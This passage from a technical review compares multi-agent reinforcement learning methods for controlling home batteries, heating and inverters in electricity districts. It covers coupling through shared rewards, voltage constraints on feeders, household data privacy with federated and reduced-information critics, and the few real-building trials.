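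Savino and colleagues provide the best test of coupling, because they changed only the weight on the district load. With ten Texan homes and a purely selfish reward, and so no coupling, the attention method reduced the variance of the load by 10.3% relative to the timetable, while independent SAC increased it by 24.3%. The gap between them was about 35 percentage points. It grew to 55 points when three quarters of the weight was on the district load.

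Coupling may account for about 20 points of the attention method's 55-point lead, and the rest was there without it. The gap widened by 14 points in the 25-home district and by 3 to 4 points in the three Californian districts, but it narrowed by 6 points in the Texan district of 100 homes. The data support the idea that a centralised critic helps more when homes affect each other, at least in smaller districts, but most of the attention method's lead comes from something else.

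The energy market fits this explanation too, since its agents depend on one another to trade and all three algorithms did worse there without centralised training. The tracking task is an exception. Its reward couples all 25 homes by penalising the whole district's deviation from the target, but MAPPO still did worse than independent SAC. Coupling is therefore necessary for a centralised critic to be useful, but not sufficient.

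### Rewards and kinds of critic

Across the six comparisons, independent learners did better in both studies with a fully shared reward, while a centralised critic did better where agents had at least partly separate rewards. This is nearly the reverse of what would be expected, because credit assignment should make independent learners struggle most under a shared reward.

The type of critic could explain this. In both studies with a shared reward, the centralised method was MAPPO, whose critic does not separate the homes' contributions as MADDPG's critic and the attention critic can. If so, MAPPO did worse because it had to train a larger critic that did not help with credit assignment.

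Two results limit this explanation. When Savino and colleagues made the reward fully shared, every method they tried, including the attention method, did poorly in districts of more than ten homes. In Atrazhev's tests, where every controller did badly, a joint reward hurt the independent learners but not MAPPO. None of the comparisons used both kinds of critic on the same district with the same reward, an experiment that would settle the question.

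How the reward was defined affected results more consistently than whether the agents shared it. A district term that rewards uneven loads, or a flattening term that ignores the coupling between buildings, changes what the best controller would do. Two studies that both report a "peak" may therefore have trained their agents for different goals.

### What the agents could see

In the tracking task, the independent SAC and MAPPO agents observed the constant target but not the district's total load. Only the optimisers in MPC and the hybrid received the total load during operation.

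This missing information may be why MAPPO gained nothing from its critic there. It also means the comparison with MPC and the hybrid reflects differences in information as much as in method. Adding the district load to each learner's observations would test this, but Mohammadi and colleagues did not try it.

Agents that observed the district's state had mixed results. Pinto and colleagues' separate controllers observed the total load and did well. In the energy market, every agent observed system-wide measures, but independent SAC still collapsed. Salazar-Peña and colleagues credit these signals for the success of independent asynchronous PPO, but all nine combinations received them, so the comparison cannot show how much they contributed. Agents plausibly need to see the district's state to track a target hour by hour, but the market results show that this does not make independent learning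 stable.

### Replay, tuning and training data

Independent SAC failed outright in one of the five comparisons that report figures for it. It beat MAPPO in the tracking task and a central SAC controller in Pinto and colleagues' district, and it came within a few percent of MADDPG on cost. It did much worse than the attention critic on cost, but not always on peak demand. Replaying data collected before neighbouring agents changed their policies therefore cannot be enough on its own to make independent SAC fail.

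The amount of training helps explain why SAC and PPO rank differently across studies. Within a single study, Khouja and colleagues found that SAC improved fastest at first and then levelled off, while independent PPO caught up slowly and finished ahead. Their runs lasted about six million steps, or roughly 2,700 passes through the same three months at hourly resolution. Independent SAC compared best with the other algorithms in studies with little data, where it could learn from each hour many times. In the tracking task, MAPPO had only a single January of data, 720 hours for each home, which may not have been varied enough to learn from.

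Khouja and colleagues trained MAPPO and independent PPO for the same six million steps, so a difference in training length does not explain why MAPPO did worse. Variation between random seeds is a better candidate, because a method whose results vary widely can win or lose a comparison depending on which runs a researcher reports.

Tuning matters most in the studies that introduced a new method. Savino and colleagues gave SAC the same learning rate as their own attention method, and SAC then failed at a single-home task that it should manage. Comparisons with that baseline are therefore weak evidence about independent learning. Khouja and colleagues, who proposed no algorithm, put the same effort into tuning every method, which makes their ranking the fairest of the six for the district they used.

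Even a fair ranking of controllers in one district may not hold in another. Pinto and colleagues trained their controllers on Houston's climate, then ran them in Atlanta's and Chicago's without retraining. Separate controllers saved 3.6 percentage points more on cost than the central one in Houston and 4.2 points more in Atlanta. In Chicago, where cooler summers left less cooling to shift, the central controller saved 0.2 points more.

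## Network limits, private data and real buildings

Most simulated districts simply add up the homes' demand, so 3 kW drawn by one home counts the same as 3 kW drawn by any other. On a real street the homes share a cable, and a kilowatt drawn at the far end lowers the voltage more than one drawn beside the transformer. Real streets also have no simulator that already holds every home's data, and few researchers have run learning controllers on real streets.

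### Why location matters

Grid operators usually allow the voltage at each connection to deviate by 5% from its nominal value. Engineers express voltage as a fraction of the nominal value ("per unit"), so the permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05. For a single cable leading to a home, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, give the approximate voltage drop as

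$$\Delta v=\frac{r\,p+x\,q}{v}$$

Here $r$ and $x$ are the cable's resistance and reactance, and $p$ is the home's power consumption minus its solar output. Reactive power $q$ flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment without doing useful work, but it still loads the cable. The voltage falls when the home draws power from the grid and rises when it exports solar power.

On a feeder with many homes, each stretch of cable carries the power of every home beyond it, so the drops add up:

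$$v_i\approx v_0-\sum_j\big(R_{ij}\,p_j+X_{ij}\,q_j\big)$$

$R_{ij}$ and $X_{ij}$ are the resistance and reactance of the cable that homes $i$ and $j$ have in common on the way to the transformer. Suppose ten homes are spaced evenly along a feeder, and each kilowatt flowing through one stretch lowers the voltage by 0.02%. Three ways of charging batteries produce the same district load:

| Who charges | District load | Voltage drop at the last home |
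|---|---|---|
| The five nearest homes, 6 kW each | 30 kW | 1.8% |
| All ten homes, 3 kW each | 30 kW | 3.3% |
| The five farthest homes, 6 kW each | 30 kW | 4.8% |

When homes affect one another only through the district load, a critic needs only the broadcast total to account for the neighbours' current actions. On this feeder, it also needs information about which neighbours are drawing the power. MADDPG's critic receives each home's action separately, so it can learn how much weight to give each one. A shared policy network needs an input that indicates each home's position, because an action at the far end of the feeder changes the last home's voltage ten times as much as the same action at the first home.

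Rewarding each home for its own voltage is simple, but it gives some homes that could help no incentive to do so. If all ten homes charge at 5 kW, the voltage drop is 5.5% at the last home and exceeds 5% only at the last three. The seventh home sees a drop of 4.9% and has no reason to charge less, although its charging lowers the last home's voltage 70% as much as the last home's own charging does.

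Solar inverters can also correct the voltage by drawing or supplying reactive power, but this increases losses in the cable, which are proportional to $p^2+q^2$. If a home exports 4 kW through a cable whose resistance is twice its reactance, it would have to draw 8 kvar to cancel the voltage rise, which multiplies the losses by five. An inverter oversized by 20%, running 5 kW panels at full output, can draw only about 3.3 kvar. Charging a battery at 2 kW halves the rise and cuts the losses to a quarter, so shifting load can relieve the voltage problem with lower losses than reactive power can.

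### Experiments with voltage limits

Each agent in Wang and colleagues' benchmark is a solar inverter, not a battery, and chooses every three minutes what share of its available reactive power to use. The three simulated networks have 6, 22 and 38 agents, and the solar capacity is 2.5 to 4 times the rated load, which makes high voltages likely. All agents share one reward, which penalises voltage deviations across the whole network and, with a smaller weight, the use of reactive power. The network owner collects all the measurements in each region and sends them to every agent there, so the agents still need regional communication in operation.

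Seven algorithms were each trained with five random seeds and scored on power losses and on the share of time steps in which every voltage stayed within limits.

| Algorithm | Critic | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Centralised | Generally good on all three networks |
| MATD3 | Centralised | Generally good on all three networks |
| Independent DDPG | Separate | In the middle on all three |
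| COMA | Centralised | Good voltages with 6 agents, worse with more; high losses |
| SQDDPG (splits the shared value by each agent's marginal contribution) | Centralised | Good voltages with 6 and 22 agents, worst with 38 |
| MAPPO | Centralised | Poor |
| IPPO | Separate | Poor |

Centralised training helped DDPG, as expected given the coupling between the inverters. It did not visibly help PPO, and both versions of PPO failed. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's cautious updates make it too slow to adapt to fast changes in the network. But they allowed each update to change an action's probability by up to 40%, twice the usual limit. It is at least as plausible that PPO learned too little, because it updated its policy only once per simulated half-day, while the off-policy methods updated four times as often and reused older data.

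It is still unclear whether MAPPO does badly under shared rewards because its critic does not see the agents' actions. In the benchmark, MADDPG, whose critic does see them, did well under the same shared reward. However, independent PPO did as badly as MAPPO, so the weakness may lie in PPO rather than the critic. Wang and colleagues did not test SAC, so their results don't show how independent SAC would perform.

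The shape of the voltage penalty also mattered. The researchers tried a penalty proportional to the voltage deviation, one proportional to its square, and a bowl-shaped one that is gentle inside the limits and steep outside. Averaged over the algorithms, the proportional penalty worked best with 6 agents, the bowl-shaped one with 22 and the squared one with 38.

Even the good learners did not clearly outperform droop control, an older rule that sets each inverter's reactive power in proportion to the voltage deviation it measures locally. In the smallest network, MADDPG and droop control both kept the voltage of a difficult connection within limits on a summer day and a winter day. MADDPG had lower losses than droop control, but an optimiser with a full model of the network had the lowest. On a winter day in the largest network, the MADDPG agents pushed reactive power in the wrong direction,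 which raised both losses and voltage deviations. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because one policy had to serve all seasons.

*GridLearn* (2021) adapts CityLearn by adding a power-flow model, which calculates voltages across the grid. Its agents control equipment on the buildings' side of the electricity meter, and they reduced the number of overvoltages by about a third. In *MuFlex*, Wu, Korolija and Tang (2025) point out that GridLearn holds thermal demand constant, so its agents could not use the warmth stored in a building's walls. The GridLearn study has no centralised learner for comparison.

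*AutoB2G* (Zhang, Sethuvenkatraman and colleagues, 2026) connected CityLearn's second version to detailed grid simulators. Much of the paper describes a language-model system that assembles such simulations from written requests, but it also tests building controllers. The tests used eight buildings on a low-voltage feeder from a catalogue of more than 90,000 Australian feeders. SAC and PPO were each trained with and without a voltage term in the reward, with three seeds. The table shows cost and electricity use relative to no active control.

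| | No active control | Rules | SAC | SAC, voltage term | PPO | PPO, voltage term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage readings outside limits | 35.2% | 42.1% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Electricity cost | 100% | 118.9% | 80.0% | 68.1% | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| Electricity use | 100% | 122.0% | 79.9% | 68.2% | 78.9% | 71.3% |
| Deviation below the temperature setting | 0.2°C | 0.6°C | 3.1°C | 4.7°C | 6.4°C | 7.3°C |

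The voltage term reduced violations for both algorithms, but much of the gain seems to have come from colder rooms. Without control, the feeder's average voltage was only 0.955, so using less heat was enough to raise it. Among the four learned controllers, those that kept rooms colder had fewer violations. No household would accept rooms 7°C below the setting, so the 0.1% violation rate is poor evidence that the controllers learned to coordinate. *AutoB2G* compares algorithms and rewards but does not compare independent with centralised training. Of the three voltage studies, only the 2021 benchmark does, and its results favour a centralised critic only for DDPG.

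### Who holds the household data

In real homes, the observations that a centralised critic needs for training are private. As Qin and colleagues point out, a car's charging times show when its owner comes and goes, and comfort limits show what temperature the occupants like. No single company normally holds all of this data. The utility's meter records the net load, while the makers of the thermostat and the car usually hold the indoor temperatures and the car's charge level.

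Independent learners avoid the need to pool data only if their rewards are local. *Decentralized Voltage Control with Peer-to-peer Energy Trading in a Distribution Network* (Feng, Liu and Chen, 2022) calls pooling data for MADDPG a potentially major hurdle in practice and uses fully decentralised learners instead. Each learner's reward includes an equal share of a penalty for voltage violations anywhere on the network. Computing that penalty requires solving the network's power-flow equations with every participant's net load, which the paper suggests a utility could do.

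Some methods keep the centralised critic but give it less information. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Smart Community Energy Management* introduces one called LSD-MADDPG. Each home's critic receives its own observations and action, plus two coarse numbers from every other home. The first is 0.1 if the rooms are comfortable and 1 if they are not. The second is 0.1 if the car's battery is at least 80% full, 0.5 if it is between 50% and 80%, and 1 if it is lower. Because the critic does not receive the other homes' actions, MADDPG's argument for stationarity no longer applies.

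LSD-MADDPG performed almost as well as full MADDPG in a two-day test with three buildings, with a total reward of 38.69 against 38.72. It also reduced the peak most and divided the rewards most evenly among the buildings. Independent learners did worse on peak reduction and total reward, though they charged the cars well. During training, average rewards were 0.271 for LSD-MADDPG, 0.270 for independent learners and 0.269 for full MADDPG, with standard deviations between 0.007 and 0.012.

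This test could hardly have shown any drawback to sharing less data. The three buildings were identical and their cars were home during the same hours, so each home's state was already a good estimate of its neighbours' states. The rooms stayed comfortable throughout the two days, so the first coarse number hardly changed. A street where some cars come home at 4 p.m. and others at midnight would be a harder test.

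Qin and colleagues share even less. Each household keeps a critic $V_i(o_i)$ over its own observations and reports only the resulting value. A coordinator adds these up to $V_{\text{tot}}$ and computes one error for everyone:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V_{\text{tot}}(o')-V_{\text{tot}}(o)$$

The gradient of $V_{\text{tot}}$ with respect to household $i$'s weights depends only on $V_i$, so the household needs only $\delta$ to update its critic and actor at home. The reward $r$ is minus the cost of running the generators, which depends on their total output. In the later version of the work, *Scalable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Residential Load Scheduling Under Data Governance* (2025), Qin, Dong and colleagues replace the sum with a learned function of the household critics. They report performance comparable to that of a leading method that has no data limits.

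The 2025 abstract describes household privacy as completely preserved, which goes too far. A value estimate summarises the home's situation, so if it drops every evening when a car arrives with an empty battery, it would reveal roughly when the car arrives. The estimate still reveals far less than a full record of temperatures and charge levels.

In federated training, each home trains a network on its own records and sends the network's weights, rather than the records, to a server, which combines the weights into a common network and sends that back (*Privacy Protection in Prosumer Energy Management Based on Federated Learning*, 2025). *A Digital Twin-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Vehicle-to-Grid Coordination* (2025) attributes the multi-agent version to privacy concerns about centralised training, and cites applications to car charging and to energy trading between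 smart buildings.

Federated training lets homes learn from one another's experience, so each needs less data of its own. Unlike centralised training, it gives no critic access to what the other homes did in the same hour. Giving every home the same network can also undo useful differences. If one home has learned to charge in hour A and another in hour B, averaging their networks is likely to make them behave alike. Personalised versions let each home adapt the common network. *Generalising Battery Control in Net-Zero Buildings via Personalised Federated RL* (2024) applies this to home batteries, aiming for controllers that work across different buildings.

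A home may not need its neighbours' data to help regulate voltage. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) trains each agent against an estimate of the voltage at its own meter instead of a central model of the network. Liu, Giraldo and colleagues, who describe the same approach, represent the grid as seen from one meter by a Thévenin model, a fixed voltage source behind a single resistance and reactance. In simulation, the estimate was accurate enough for the agents to learn useful policies. Neighbours still affect each agent, because their behaviour changes the apparent source voltage. The method therefore adds a coordination layer to limit the voltage violations that arise when agents react too strongly.

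### When buildings join, leave or change equipment

MADDPG's critics take a fixed number of inputs, so they can't be used unchanged when a home joins the district. The actors keep working because each uses only its own home's data, but they learned to cooperate with the previous neighbours. An actor that learned to leave its home's battery idle because a neighbour's large battery was sufficient will still leave it idle after the neighbour moves away. Independent learners with local rewards can keep learning, while a CTDE method has to start collecting every home's data again.

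New equipment can disrupt coordination as much as new neighbours can. CityLearn expresses battery actions as fractions of capacity, so the same actor output moves twice as much energy when the battery is twice the size. If ten homes each correct a tenth of any excess in the district load, they remove it in one step. If all ten then double their battery capacity without retraining their actors, each corrects a fifth, so a 4 kW excess becomes a 4 kW shortfall, then an excess again, and the load keeps oscillating.

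Copying a trained actor from another home is the easiest way to give a new home a controller. *MERLIN* (Nweye, Sankaranarayanan and Nagy, 2023) tested this with a year of meter data from 17 real homes in Fontana, California, all built to generate about as much energy as they use. It recreated the homes in CityLearn and gave each a 6.4 kWh battery with its own independent learner, although only eight of the real homes had batteries. For a baseline, it simulated the three rules that the real batteries followed and chose the one that best matched the measured battery use.

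The independent learners did better than this rule on both building-level and district-level measures. A policy trained in any one of the homes performed about as well in the others, despite differences in how the occupants lived. Training on five months of data instead of a full year made little difference, even though the shorter period missed some of the seasons.

All the homes faced the same tariff, which on summer weekdays was more than twice as high from 4 to 9 p.m. as at other times. The best battery schedule under such a tariff is much the same in every home, which probably explains why the policies transferred so well but also makes copied controllers prone to charging at the same time. Because the household loads were recordings, the simulated batteries could not influence the occupants, and none of the learned policies ran in the actual homes.

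### Trials in physical buildings

Three trials ran learned controllers on physical buildings or heating systems. None of them tested several agents learning together on a live electricity grid.

The closest field test is a four-week pilot by Gokhale and Tiben (2023), described in *Real-World Implementation of Reinforcement Learning Based Energy Coordination*, in which eight homes had to follow a shared power target. Reinforcement learning used only data from the individual households to rank which homes should use their flexible equipment next. A conventional feedback controller then used that ranking to decide in real time how much power to call on. The homes tracked the target satisfactorily without any building models or simulator. Because the conventional controller handled the joint response, the learners did not have to account for one another's actions, much as heat-pump agents do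 not have to handle the district's target when a central optimiser does so.

*Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control* (Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik, 2026) reports the longest of the three trials. The controllers ran for a full heating season in several neighbouring buildings on a district heating network, without simulation or pre-training. Heating energy use was 29.7% lower than a baseline from several earlier years and 7.9% lower than in the previous year, which was warmer. Peak demand also fell, and the occupants stayed comfortable. Water returned to the network 3.85°C cooler, a sign that the buildings extracted more heat from it.

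The gap between 29.7% and 7.9% shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Both figures compare different years, and although the researchers adjusted for temperature, other things may have changed. A heat network is also easier to control than a feeder, because hot water in the pipes and warm walls absorb short mismatches between supply and demand that would immediately change the voltage on a feeder.

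The third trial took place in a laboratory, and its agents shared a heating system rather than a power grid. In *A Laboratory Test of an Offline-trained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Blad, Bøgh and colleagues trained agents offline for a floor-heating system in Denmark with two temperature zones, then ran them under real weather.

Recent work on larger groups of buildings has stayed in simulation. Wu and colleagues tested SAC on detailed physical models of four offices, where it cut the combined peak by nearly 12% while keeping the rooms comfortable. Sajid, Li and Qi reviewed 70 studies of multi-agent demand response published from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 55 reported a peak reduction, but only 16 tested robustness, and 11 examined whether the controllers would transfer to other settings or work under realistic deployment conditions.
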